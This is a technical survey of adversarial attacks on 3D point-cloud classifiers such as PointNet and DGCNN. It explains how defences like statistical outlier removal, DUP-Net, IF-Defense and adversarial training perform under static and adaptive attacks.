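# Defences for 3D point-cloud models against adversarial attacks, compared with adversarial training

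## How point-cloud models work and how they are attacked

A point cloud is an unordered set of three-dimensional coordinates sampled from the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners (LiDAR) and depth cameras produce point clouds, and self-driving cars, drones and robots use neural networks to recognise what the points belong to. Like image classifiers, these networks can misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. An attacker can shift, add or delete points so that a network labels a bottle as something else, although a person looking at the same points would still see a bottle.

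Some defences clean the input before the classifier receives it, and others change the classifier. Both are usually compared with adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst perturbations an attack can find within a fixed limit. Papers score a defence by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test objects the model classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the paper also states which attack was used and how large a change it was allowed to make.

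### From a set of points to a class

A file can list n points in n! different orders, all describing the same object, so the classifier's answer must not depend on the order. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, met this requirement with a function of the form

f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = γ( max h(xᵢ) )

Here h is a small neural network that processes each point separately, using the same weights, and turns its three coordinates into 1,024 feature values. Max pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points. A final network, γ, converts these 1,024 maxima into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. (Two auxiliary networks also align the points and their features to a standard pose.) Shuffling the points does not change the maxima, so the prediction stays the same.

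Max pooling was chosen for its accuracy as well as its convenience. In a stripped-down version of the network, max pooling gave 87.1% accuracy, against 83.8% for averaging the features and 83.0% for a learned weighted sum. A network that read the points as a sorted list reached only 45.0%. The full model, with both alignment networks, reached 89.2%.

With max pooling, a single point can determine the value of a feature for the whole object, or have no effect at all. Suppose h produces two features, and points A, B and C receive the values (0.2, 0.7), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3). The pooled result is (0.9, 0.7). The first value comes from B and the second from A, so deleting C changes nothing. Adding a fourth point with the values (1.5, 0.0) changes the pooled result to (1.5, 0.7), so one new point has replaced one of the two values that describe the object.

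Qi and colleagues proved that, in general, every cloud has a critical set of points that fully determines the output, and that this set has at most as many points as there are pooled features. In their figures, the critical points trace the object's skeleton. They presented this property as a source of robustness, and it does protect against accidental damage. When they removed half of the points, accuracy fell by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which to remove. An attacker, however, chooses points deliberately, and the critical set is a good place to start.

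Because h handles each point alone, PointNet does not directly capture local shape. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) captures it in stages. At each stage, the model picks well-spread centre points, gathers the neighbours within a fixed radius of each centre, and runs a small PointNet on every neighbourhood, so later stages summarise increasingly large regions. DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the point's position and its offset to each neighbour, (xᵢ, xⱼ − xᵢ). It rebuilds these links at every layer using distance in feature space instead of physical distance, so points on the two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours in deeper layers. Both models still rely on max pooling.

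### The objects used for testing

Most robustness papers use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 classes such as aeroplane, chair and piano. It comes from ModelNet, a larger collection that Wu, Song and colleagues assembled in *3D ShapeNets* (2014). The standard split has 9,843 CAD models for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from each CAD model's surface and rescale them so that the coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The shapes are complete and free of noise.

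Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built ScanObjectNN from real scans of indoor scenes. It has 2,902 objects in 15 classes, with holes, uneven density and bits of background. The easiest variant contains only the object's own points. For the hardest variant, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the box around each object before cutting out its contents, so a sample of a chair may include part of a wall and lack part of the chair. This variant has 11,416 training and 2,882 test samples, according to *Let Images Give You More* (2022). The accuracies below are percentages measured without an attack.

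| Model | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN, object only | ScanObjectNN, hardest | Trained on ModelNet40, tested on hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2 | 79.2 | 68.2 | 31.1 |
| PointNet++ | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 32.0 |
| DGCNN | 92.2 | 86.2 | 78.1 | 36.8 |

For the last column, Uy and colleagues used the 11 classes that the two datasets share and removed the background, and the models still misclassified about two thirds of the objects. An unattacked PointNet reaches 68.2% on the hardest scans, so a robust accuracy of 60% is a much better result there than on ModelNet40. A defence that assumes an evenly covered surface probably also works better on CAD models than on scans full of holes.

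### The attacker's problem

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem. Given a cloud x, a classifier F and a wrong class t′ that the attacker has picked, find the altered cloud x′ that solves

minimise D(x, x′) subject to F(x′) = t′

where D measures how far the two clouds differ. The constraint is hard to handle directly, so they followed an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for images (papers abbreviate it to C&W) and minimised a sum instead:

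ℓ(x′) + λ · D(x, x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(0, highest score of any other class − score of t′)

If "bottle" scores 7 and the target "piano" scores 4, ℓ is 3, and it drops to zero once the score for "piano" reaches the score for "bottle". The weight λ sets how heavily visible change is penalised. This attack is targeted, whereas an untargeted attack is easier because it succeeds with any wrong class, so success rates for the two kinds are not comparable.

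PGD, short for projected gradient descent, turns the problem around. It fixes the allowed change in advance and makes the model's loss as large as possible within it. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, give the update as

Xₜ₊₁ = Π( Xₜ + α · normalise(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the permitted region back to its edge. When the bound applies to each coordinate separately (the L∞ norm), attacks usually normalise the gradient by keeping only the sign of each component.

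Suppose a point starts at (0.30, −0.20, 0.50), with a bound ε of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02. Earlier steps have moved it to (0.34, −0.22, 0.50), where the gradient is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1). The gradient's signs are (+, −, +), so the next step moves the point to (0.36, −0.24, 0.52). The first coordinate is now 0.06 from its start, which exceeds the bound, so Π sets it back to 0.35, giving (0.35, −0.24, 0.52). PGD does this for all 1,024 points at once and repeats it, 200 times in the tests by Sun and colleagues. In those tests, PointNet's accuracy fell from 88.3% on clean clouds to 7.1% under PGD with ε = 0.01 and 1.3% with ε = 0.05 (2.5% of the coordinate range).

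The name PGD doesn't always refer to this attack, which can mislead readers comparing papers. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) uses it for a method that projects each moved point back onto the mesh triangle it was sampled from. This restricts where points can go much more tightly.

### Measuring the change

When the attacker only moves points, every altered point has a known original, and ordinary norms work. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, L∞ its largest single component, and L0 can count the points that moved. After points have been added or deleted, this pairing is gone. The usual substitutes match each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. In the versions that Xiang and colleagues used, for an original cloud S and an altered cloud S′:

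Hausdorff distance = the largest value, over all y in S′, of the squared distance from y to the nearest point of S

Chamfer distance = the average of those same squared distances

The choice of distance measure affects which changes count as small. If an attack adds one stray point at a distance of 0.3 from a cloud of 1,024 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the Hausdorff distance is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The Chamfer distance averages this over 1,025 points, giving about 0.00009, so an attack that minimises Chamfer distance can add a few conspicuous outliers while keeping the distance small.

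Both formulas also measure in only one direction, from S′ to S. If an attacker deletes the whole wing of an aeroplane, every remaining point still coincides with an original one, so both distances are zero. Xiang and colleagues did not need to cover this case because they did not let their attacker remove points. Two-sided versions also measure from S to S′, so the missing wing makes the distance greater than zero. For Chamfer distance, *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adds the averages for the two directions, while the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) adds plain sums. A distance budget from one paper therefore can't be applied to another without checking the formula.

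### The attacks that recur in tests

Most attacks shift points. The iterative fast gradient method (IFGM) repeats small steps along the loss gradient, much as PGD does. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, ran an untargeted version for ten steps on ModelNet40 objects that the models had classified correctly. It fooled PointNet on 90.1% of them, against 58.8% for a single step. It succeeded 96.4% of the time on PointNet++, so the more elaborate architecture was no safer. PointNet had classified about 90% of all objects correctly, so its robust accuracy under the ten-step attack was roughly 9%.

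The way an attack normalises the gradient affects how the altered cloud looks. If the limit applies to the cloud as a whole, a few points with large gradients account for most of the movement and become outliers. A separate limit for each point prevents this, and the attack still succeeded on 88.1% of objects. When Liu and colleagues let points slide only within the object's surface, which changes little more than how densely the points cover it, success on PointNet fell to 26.0%.

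One version of Xiang and colleagues' optimisation attack, which later papers call Perturb, moves existing points under an L2 penalty. It made PointNet predict every target class they tried. The KNN attack, by Tsai and colleagues, adds a penalty based on each point's distance to its nearest neighbours, which pulls stray points back towards the surface.

Two further attacks by Xiang and colleagues keep the object's original points and add new ones. The first, called Add, places new points on top of critical points and then shifts them until the prediction changes. It also succeeded in 100% of cases. The second, called Cluster, adds one to three compact groups of points near the object. It starts these groups from the critical points of objects in the target class, which already push the pooled features towards that class. Cluster succeeded in 99.3% of cases with three groups and 78.8% with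 one.

Dropping attacks delete the points that matter most. Deletion has no gradient, so Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, approximated it with a differentiable step: sliding a point towards the centre of the cloud, where it carries almost no information about shape. In tests on thousands of clouds, PointNet gave the same answer for deleted and centred points in more than 95% of pairs. Their algorithm scores each point by how quickly the loss would rise as the point slides inwards, removes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores and repeats. Removing 200 of 1,024 points this way cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, while removing 200 at random left it at 87.7%. The best strategy based on PointNet's critical set alone gave 58.1%, so that set contains many of the decisive points but does not rank them well.

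The early gradient attacks have a common flaw, which is that they tend to leave visible points floating off the surface. Lou and colleagues trace it to the optimisation. Nothing ties the movement of one point to that of its neighbours, and when the classifier resists, a few points escape the penalty. Filters that remove outliers benefit from this, and a high score against such attacks may reveal more about the attack than about the defence. Shape-aware attacks try to close the gap:

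- GeoA3, from *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019), penalises changes in local curvature and keeps the points evenly spread.
- SI, from Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, moves each point only within the plane that touches the surface there. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the surface, discards that component of the gradient and steps along the other two.
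- HiT, from Lou and colleagues, deforms whole patches smoothly and places them where the surface is already intricate, because people notice a dent in a flat tabletop sooner than one in the leaves of a plant.

HiT scores each point by combining its influence on the prediction with the variation of curvature around it. It moves the best-scoring points and spreads each movement over the surrounding points with a bell-shaped weight, so neighbouring points move together and no outliers arise. Lou and colleagues also 3D-printed some of the altered objects and scanned them again, and the new scans still fooled the classifier.

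*AdvPC* (2019) presents an attack meant to work on models that the attacker has not seen. It puts an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild point clouds, in front of the classifier and keeps the auto-encoder fixed while optimising the perturbation. A perturbation that survives the rebuilding depends less on the details of a single model. *Topo-ADV* (2026) alters the topology of a shape, meaning features such as its loops and separate pieces. In one example, PointNet classifies an altered aeroplane as a piano.

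### What the attacker knows, and what a test measures

Nearly all the success rates above come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can try a transfer attack, which involves building an adversarial example on a substitute model and hoping it also fools the real one. Transfer attacks often fail on point clouds because, according to *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026), perturbations tend to fit the substitute's gradients so closely that they generalise poorly to other architectures.

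The other option is to query the target model. Score-based attacks use its confidence values, and decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. Huang and colleagues combined queries with transfer. They found that the 30% of points to which one model is most sensitive overlap by 75.8% on average with those of another model, compared with 30% expected by chance. Their attack therefore ranks the points by sensitivity on a substitute model, then moves one point per query to the target, forwards or backwards along the surface, and keeps the move if confidence in the true class drops.

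A white-box attack is harder to define when a model has a defence, because the attacker may know the classifier but not the filter in front of it. In a static test, researchers compute adversarial examples once, against an undefended or different model, and feed them to the defended one. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack on the complete system, including the defence. Sun and colleagues measured 84.5% accuracy for an early filtering defence in a static test and 0% under an adaptive attack.

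Static tests, which score a defence on one fixed set of adversarial examples, still have some use because many real attackers will not know about the defence. But an attacker who learns of it can make new examples that the test does not include.

### Distillation and CLIP

Some newer defences use knowledge from models trained on other kinds of data, and they rely on two ideas from outside the 3D field. The first is knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The student may copy the teacher's output probabilities, which carry more information than a label. For example, "80% chair, 15% stool" also indicates that chairs resemble stools. The student may instead copy the teacher's internal features, using a penalty such as ‖student features − teacher features‖² added to the usual classification loss. The teacher's weights normally stay fixed during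 training, and the student runs without the teacher afterwards. In cross-modal distillation, the two networks take different kinds of input. A student that takes point clouds learns to match the features that a teacher computes from pictures of the same object or text describing it.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a common source of such teachers. It has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. For each batch, training raised the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowered it for all the mismatched pairs. As a result, a photograph of a chair lies close to the words "a photo of a chair" in a shared space. To classify a new picture, one encodes a sentence for each candidate class and picks the sentence nearest the picture, which requires no labelled examples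 of those classes. Neither encoder takes point clouds as input, so one can either project the cloud into depth images from several viewpoints and pass those to the image encoder, or train a separate 3D encoder whose vectors land near those of the matching pictures and captions.

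## Filtering and rebuilding the input: outlier removal, DUP-Net and IF-Defense

Many early attacks leave a few points floating off the object's surface, so a natural first defence is to delete suspicious points before the classifier processes the cloud. Researchers call this purification. The simplest versions only delete points and leave the classifier unchanged. Later versions also try to rebuild the parts of the shape that the attack or the filter has removed.

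### Deleting points

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random. An adversarial cloud often depends on the exact positions of a few points, whereas the object's shape remains recognisable after many points are removed, so random deletion tends to disrupt the attack more than the shape. In *DUP-Net*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) deleted 500 of each object's 1,024 points. This raised PointNet's accuracy under a C&W attack with an L2 penalty from 0.7% to 64.7%, but lowered its accuracy on clean clouds from 88.3% to 83.0%.

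Statistical outlier removal (SOR), which Rusu and colleagues had proposed for cleaning up 3D scans, chooses its points by their distance from the rest. For each point xᵢ it computes dᵢ, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and keeps the point only if

dᵢ < μ + α · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. Zhou and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose a cloud has five points with average distances of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.20. The mean is 0.058 and the standard deviation about 0.071, so the threshold is 0.058 + 1.1 × 0.071, or about 0.136. SOR deletes the last point and keeps the other four.

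SOR's threshold depends on the cloud, so it deletes points from clean clouds too. If the distances followed a bell curve, about one point in seven would lie more than 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. PointNet's accuracy on clean clouds was 86.5% with SOR, which was a smaller drop than with random deletion.

A small shift spread over all the points can get past the filter for the same reason. Suppose five points on a smooth surface are each about 0.02 from their neighbours, and an attacker moves them so that the distances become 0.04, 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05. Every distance has at least doubled, but the mean has risen to 0.046 and the standard deviation is only 0.005. The threshold is now about 0.051, so SOR deletes nothing. Compact clusters of added points can pass too, since with k = 2 each point's nearest neighbours are inside the cluster.

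Statistical outlier removal (SOR) restored PointNet's accuracy to 81.4% against the C&W attack that shifts points, well above random deletion (simple random sampling, SRS). Zhou and colleagues checked 300 clouds and found that SOR usually deleted a larger share of the most displaced points than random selection did. SOR's accuracy advantage almost disappeared when the attack added points instead. With a Hausdorff penalty, SOR reached 59.8% and SRS 58.8%.

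Liu and colleagues compared a similar filter with adversarial training. They used the ten nearest neighbours, set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean, and tested PointNet on 16 ModelNet40 classes that are easy to tell apart. The version of their ten-step gradient attack that tends to produce outliers caused errors on 74.2% of the objects that the undefended model had classified correctly. Adversarial training reduced this to 37.1%, outlier removal to 16.2%, and deleting the 100 points with the largest gradients to 19.9%.

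They then limited each point's movement separately, which prevents outliers. With outlier removal, the error rate still rose only to 19.7%, so the filter must do more than catch stray points. Deleting any points probably disturbs a finely tuned perturbation, as it does with SRS. The adversarially trained model made errors on 59.1% of the objects, only slightly fewer than the undefended model's 64.5%. But it had trained only on examples from a single-step attack, and none of the attacks was designed to account for the filter.

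Attacks that move neighbouring points together are harder to filter. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, tested SOR and SRS against HiT, which deforms whole patches smoothly. PointNet's robust accuracy was 16.7% with SOR and 17.7% with SRS. Against several older attacks, SOR kept it above 80%.

### DUP-Net: filtering, then adding points

A filter can only remove points, so it can't help when the attacker has already deleted the important ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore followed SOR with PU-Net, a network that makes sparse clouds denser, and called the combination DUP-Net (denoiser and upsampler network). PU-Net learns from small patches of 3D models. One part of its training loss keeps the output close to the true surface, and another keeps the points from bunching up. The version trained on ModelNet40 doubles the number of points to 2,048.

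Rebuilding the input assumes that natural shapes occupy a small region (a "manifold") of the space of all possible point clouds, and that adversarial perturbations push a cloud out of it. A network that has learned to produce only natural surfaces should bring the cloud back.

The tests support this only in part. Against the C&W shifting attack, PU-Net alone raised PointNet's accuracy to 23.9%, SOR alone to 81.4%, and the two together to 84.5%, so most of the gain came from SOR. Against the deletion of 200 salient points, PU-Net alone did best. PointNet's accuracy was 39.1% without a defence, 36.8% with SOR, 48.1% with PU-Net and 43.7% with both. SOR removed more points from objects that were already missing some, and PU-Net's upsampling had to offset that loss.

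Upsampling is also limited in what it can restore. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an attack had deleted the head of an aeroplane. PU-Net placed its new points close to the surviving ones, so the cloud became denser but the head was still missing.

The extra density makes some classifiers less accurate. DGCNN builds its features from each point's nearest neighbours, and after upsampling those neighbours are much closer than they were in training. Wu and colleagues found that adding DUP-Net cut DGCNN's clean accuracy from 91.5% to 53.5%. Zhou and colleagues had already seen the problem in a transfer test. On shifted clouds made to fool PointNet, DGCNN's accuracy was 91.2% without DUP-Net and 40.7% with it. They concluded that their defence doesn't suit transferred attacks, where the target model is often more accurate without it.

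### IF-Defense: moving points to a predicted surface

IF-Defense, by Wu and colleagues, tries to recover the object's surface using an implicit function, which gives the probability that a given position in space lies inside the object. The surface is the set of positions where this probability equals a chosen value. One neural network compresses the input cloud into a code z, and a second network f takes z and a position and returns the probability. Both networks learn only from clean objects, without class labels.

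IF-Defense starts with SOR. It then treats the coordinates of the remaining points as variables and adjusts them in 200 small optimisation steps to reduce the sum of two losses. (If points are missing, it duplicates some first, to bring the number back to what the classifier expects.) The geometry loss is

L_G = Σ cross-entropy( f(z, xᵢ), τ )

with τ set to 0.2. It is lowest when every point has a predicted probability of 0.2. A point at 0.7 lies too deep inside the object and moves outwards, while a point at 0.05 moves inwards. The distribution loss spreads the points over the surface:

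L_D = − Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ · exp( −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / h² )

The sum runs over each point and its five nearest neighbours, and h is 0.03. Each term is lowest at a spacing of h/√2, or about 0.021, so points closer together than that move apart, while points 0.1 apart have almost no effect on each other. This second loss matters because attacks such as KNN slide points along the surface, and the geometry loss alone can't undo that.

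Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which builds a mesh from the implicit function and samples new points from it, but it usually did worse than optimisation. Implicit functions tend to miss thin parts. In one example, the predicted surface of a chair had no legs, and PointNet classified the resampled cloud as a monitor. With optimisation, the points on the legs stayed where they were, because the predicted probability is nearly constant there and gives no gradient to move them, and PointNet recognised the chair. The predicted surface can also extend into a gap, and IF-Defense partly rebuilt the aeroplane's missing head. Naderi and Bajić describe the same visual difference after a dropping attack, with SOR leaving a sparse cloud, DUP-Net a much denser one, and IF-Defense a smooth and fairly even one.

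The table gives PointNet's percentage accuracy on ModelNet40, as measured by Wu and colleagues. The last column gives its accuracy when 200 points are deleted.

| Defence | Clean | Perturb | KNN | AdvPC | Drop 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.41 | 0.00 | 8.51 | 0.00 | 40.24 |
| SRS | 87.44 | 77.47 | 57.41 | 49.01 | 39.51 |
| SOR | 87.88 | 82.81 | 76.63 | 75.45 | 42.59 |
| DUP-Net | 87.76 | 84.56 | 80.31 | 77.55 | 46.92 |
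| IF-Defense | 87.64 | 86.30 | 86.95 | 80.72 | 64.63 |
| Adversarial training | 88.29 | 25.37 | 19.21 | 12.38 | 49.03 |

IF-Defense is only slightly better than SOR against Perturb, which produces outliers that a filter can remove. Its gains are larger against KNN and attacks that delete points. Adversarial training looks very weak here, but the comparison is unequal, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The attacker didn't know about the defences in the other rows but had full knowledge of the adversarially trained model. That model had also trained on examples from only one attack, Perturb.

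IF-Defense isn't quite ready to use with an existing classifier either. It lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary classifiers by up to 5%, so Wu and colleagues retrained them on a mixture of clean and rebuilt clouds.

All these results come from complete CAD shapes. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, Jung and colleagues found that IF-Defense cut clean accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3% for PointNet, from 86.5% to 46.6% for PointNet++ and from 87.4% to 53.2% for DGCNN. They used the dataset variant that contains only the object's own points, so stray pieces of background can't explain the loss. The most likely cause is that the implicit function had learned the shapes of complete objects and moved the points of partial scans to the wrong places. The classifiers had also not been trained on rebuilt scans, which may have lowered accuracy further.

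Under attack, PointNet with IF-Defense averaged 42.2% accuracy on these scans, only slightly below its accuracy on clean scans, so the rebuilding caused nearly all of the loss. SOR, which only deletes points, scored 79.7% on clean scans and averaged 69.4% under the same attacks, while adversarial training scored 79.3% and 72.9%. On ModelNet40, however, IF-Defense averaged 80.6% under attack and adversarial training 76.1%, so a user who relied on those results alone would choose the worse of the two defences for real scans. IF-Defense is also slower than DUP-Net, taking 3.2 seconds per object compared with 0.3 seconds in Jung and colleagues' measurements.

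### Attacks that include the defence

Zhou and colleagues argued that SOR's greatest strength against a white-box attacker is that it isn't differentiable. SOR either keeps or removes each point, and moving a point slightly usually doesn't change that decision, so the attacker gets no useful gradient from the filter. They also trained a version of PointNet with a differentiable layer that dropped points at random inside the network, and its accuracy under the C&W attacks was 0%. They took this to mean that a differentiable layer is a poor substitute for SOR, but it could equally mean that deleting points offers little protection once the attacker can compute gradients through the deletion.

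This is an example of gradient obfuscation, in which attacks fail because their gradients are missing or misleading, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had found it in many defences for image classifiers and got around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the input but replaces any non-differentiable step with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient.

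Sun and colleagues applied this idea to DUP-Net. Write g for the filter, p for the upsampler and f for the classifier, so the full system computes f(p(g(X))). The upsampler and the classifier are ordinary neural networks and pose no difficulty. For the filter, the attack works out which points SOR keeps and treats that selection as a fixed mask M, where M(xᵢ) is 1 for a point that stays and 0 for one that goes. It then approximates

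∇ f(p(g(X))) ≈ ∇ f(p(X̂)), where X̂ contains only the points with M = 1

In the five-point example above, the first four points would receive the gradient that flows back through the classifier and the upsampler, and the fifth would receive none. The attack moves the four points a little, runs SOR again to get a new mask, and repeats. The gradient is not exact, because it ignores how moving a point also shifts the threshold, but it only has to be accurate enough to find a cloud that survives the filter and still fools the classifier.

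They tested 250 ModelNet40 objects from ten classes with a targeted C&W attack, using the published DUP-Net code. For each object they searched for a suitable penalty weight in ten rounds of up to 500 steps. The table gives accuracies in percent, with one row for each system the attacker targeted.

| Attack aimed at | PointNet alone | With upsampler | With full DUP-Net | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
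| PointNet | 0.0 | 23.9 | 84.5 | 0.77 |
| PointNet and upsampler | 2.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.62 |

DUP-Net's 84.5% fell to zero once the attack accounted for the filter. The attacker needed a change about twice as large, so DUP-Net makes attacks somewhat harder, but Sun and colleagues judged that people could barely see the difference. The clouds made against the full system also fooled the undefended PointNet nearly every time, so an attacker who is unsure whether the defence is running can assume that it is.

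The choice of attack had exaggerated DUP-Net's strength in another way. C&W penalises large changes, so its examples tend to lie just beyond the point where the prediction switches, and a slight disturbance can switch it back. PGD has no such penalty, and accuracy under it with DUP-Net in place was 5.4% at a bound of 0.01 and 0.8% at 0.05, almost the same as for undefended PointNet. Sun and colleagues call these PGD attacks naive in one passage and list them with the adaptive attacks in another, so it isn't clear whether the gradients passed through the filter.

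Jung and colleagues report 84.5% accuracy for DUP-Net under an attack they also call PGD. Their attack was evidently weaker than the one Sun and colleagues tested at 0.05, since it left undefended PointNet with 11.7% accuracy rather than 1.3%.

### A filter inside the network

GvG-PointNet++, by Dong and colleagues, moves the filtering into the classifier. This version of PointNet++ learns to predict, from each local region of the object, a vector pointing to the object's centre. The prediction should be close for an undisturbed region. If it misses the true centre by more than 0.08, the network treats the region as tampered with and discards its features. The final layers classify the object from the remaining features.

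Dong and colleagues had tested this with a PGD attack that only raised the classification loss. Discarded regions pass no gradient back, so the attack loses track of them. Sun and colleagues noticed that the centre predictions come from the network itself and that an attacker can target them too. One of their attacks maximised

L_adv = L_classification − β · L_centre

where L_centre measures how far the predicted centres are from the true one. The minus sign keeps those predictions accurate, so the altered regions look innocent and stay in. The other attack did the reverse and maximised L_centre alone. This makes the network discard most of its regions, until too little remains to recognise the object.

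With a bound of 0.05 on each coordinate, accuracy was 5.4% under the original attack, 2.2% under the first new one and 0.0% under the second. This bound suits the second attack because every point gets the same allowance and the attacker can disturb nearly all the regions at once. Under an L2 limit, which favours large movements of a few points, accuracy was 15.4% to 25.2% under the original attack and 2.1% to 7.5% under the best new one, depending on the size of the limit. Much of the robustness that Dong and colleagues reported therefore came from their choice of attack, and even that attack left little accuracy when it used a per-coordinate bound. After breaking both defences, Sun and colleagues turned to adversarial training as the more promising option.

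### How far IF-Defense resists adaptive attacks

IF-Defense begins with the same filter as DUP-Net, but its 200 optimisation steps are harder to differentiate through. Wu and colleagues designed their own adaptive attack that avoids both obstacles. It doesn't target the classifier, but alters the input to distort the surface that the implicit function predicts. PointNet's accuracy fell to 65.9% and DGCNN's to 61.8%, lower than under most of the static attacks that shift points. The version of IF-Defense that resamples points from a mesh did worse, with PointNet at 56.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the decoder still turns a disturbed code into a plausible clean shape, which limits the distortion an attacker can cause.

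This is a better test than most purification papers from the period offered, but the classifier may still label a distorted surface correctly. The attack never uses the classifier's loss, so it can't steer the rebuilt cloud towards a misclassification.

Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested IF-Defense against stronger static attacks in *PointDP*, which proposes repairing inputs with a diffusion model. They criticised earlier purification papers for relying mainly on C&W-style attacks, and used PGD with a bound of 0.05 instead. IF-Defense kept 66.4% accuracy on PointNet, 52.9% on DGCNN and 45.3% on CurveNet, a more recent classifier. These attacks targeted only the classifier, and *PointDP* predicts a larger drop under a properly adaptive attack. The clean accuracies it reports for this version of IF-Defense may omit any reduction in accuracy caused by the defence, since they match those of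 the undefended models to the decimal for all six architectures.

An attack on the whole of IF-Defense seems feasible. The attacker could treat SOR as a fixed mask, as with DUP-Net, and compute gradients as if the optimisation did not move the points, which is roughly true for points already near the surface. Neither paper includes this attack, so the 65.9% that Wu and colleagues measured is best read as an upper limit on PointNet's accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence.

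## Adversarial training and the choice of pooling

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights rather than its input. It adds no component to the finished model, so a white-box attack on the model already accounts for the defence.

### The first version for point clouds

Liu and colleagues took the method from work on images by Goodfellow and colleagues. At each training iteration they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the points, shifted the cloud once along it, and averaged the loss on the clean and the shifted cloud:

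J_adv = ½ · [ J(x) + J(x + ε · g/‖g‖) ]

They set ε to 1. This limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation across the whole point cloud, so if all 1,024 points moved equally, each could move by at most about 0.03.

On the 16 easily distinguished classes, adversarial training cut PointNet's error rate under the single-step attack from 39.8% to 7.3%, measured on objects that the undefended model classified correctly. The trained model misclassified only 0.5% of these objects when they were clean. Training also cut the error rate from 40.9% to 9.0% under an attack that moves a few influential points a long way.

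The comparison with outlier removal showed that the training gave much less protection against ten-step attacks. When the attack slid points within the object's surface, training slightly increased errors, from 4.3% to 6.8%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the protection does not carry over well to perturbations with a different distribution. Single-step attacks are also a poor guide to the damage that attacks with more steps can do, which is a reason to train on stronger attacks.

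### The min-max objective and its cost

Madry and colleagues, who also worked on images, had written adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a point cloud, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is over the attacker's choice of δ, and the outer minimum is over the trainer's choice of θ. This objective prepares the model for the worst perturbation in S, whereas adding random noise to the training data would prepare it for typical ones.

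Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with PGD. In their 2020 study, Sun and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate and used seven attack steps, a recipe known as PGD-7. One training iteration runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean clouds and shift every coordinate by a random amount within the bound.
2. Apply seven PGD steps to the shifted clouds.
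3. Run the final clouds through the model, send the gradient back to the weights and update them once to lower the loss.

Each update changes the model's weak spots, so the attack has to start afresh every time a cloud comes up. Each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass, roughly the work of one ordinary training update. PGD-7 therefore needs eight such pairs per batch where ordinary training needs one, and PGD-20 needs 21. A three-hour training run takes about a day with PGD-7. *PointCAT* (2022) proposes replacing the repeated gradient steps with a noise generator, trained alongside the classifier, that produces the difficult clouds. The generator needs training too, which offsets some of the saving.

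For testing, Sun and colleagues kept the bound of 0.05 but raised the number of steps to 200 (PGD-200), since a model that withstands seven steps may fail against a longer attack. They chose the bound partly by judgement, because they knew of no quantitative study of how much distortion people tolerate in a point cloud, and relied on the altered objects still being recognisable.

### Why max pooling gets in the way

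Sun and colleagues trained PointNet, without its alignment networks, on ModelNet40. They also tested DeepSets and DSS, two other networks that accept points in any order, to see whether their findings held more widely. With its usual max pooling, adversarially trained PointNet reached 80.5% accuracy on clean clouds but only 16.1% under PGD-200. An undefended PointNet scored 1.3% under attack, so adversarial training helped, but the result is still poor given the method's strong reputation in image recognition. They traced much of this weakness to the pooling step.

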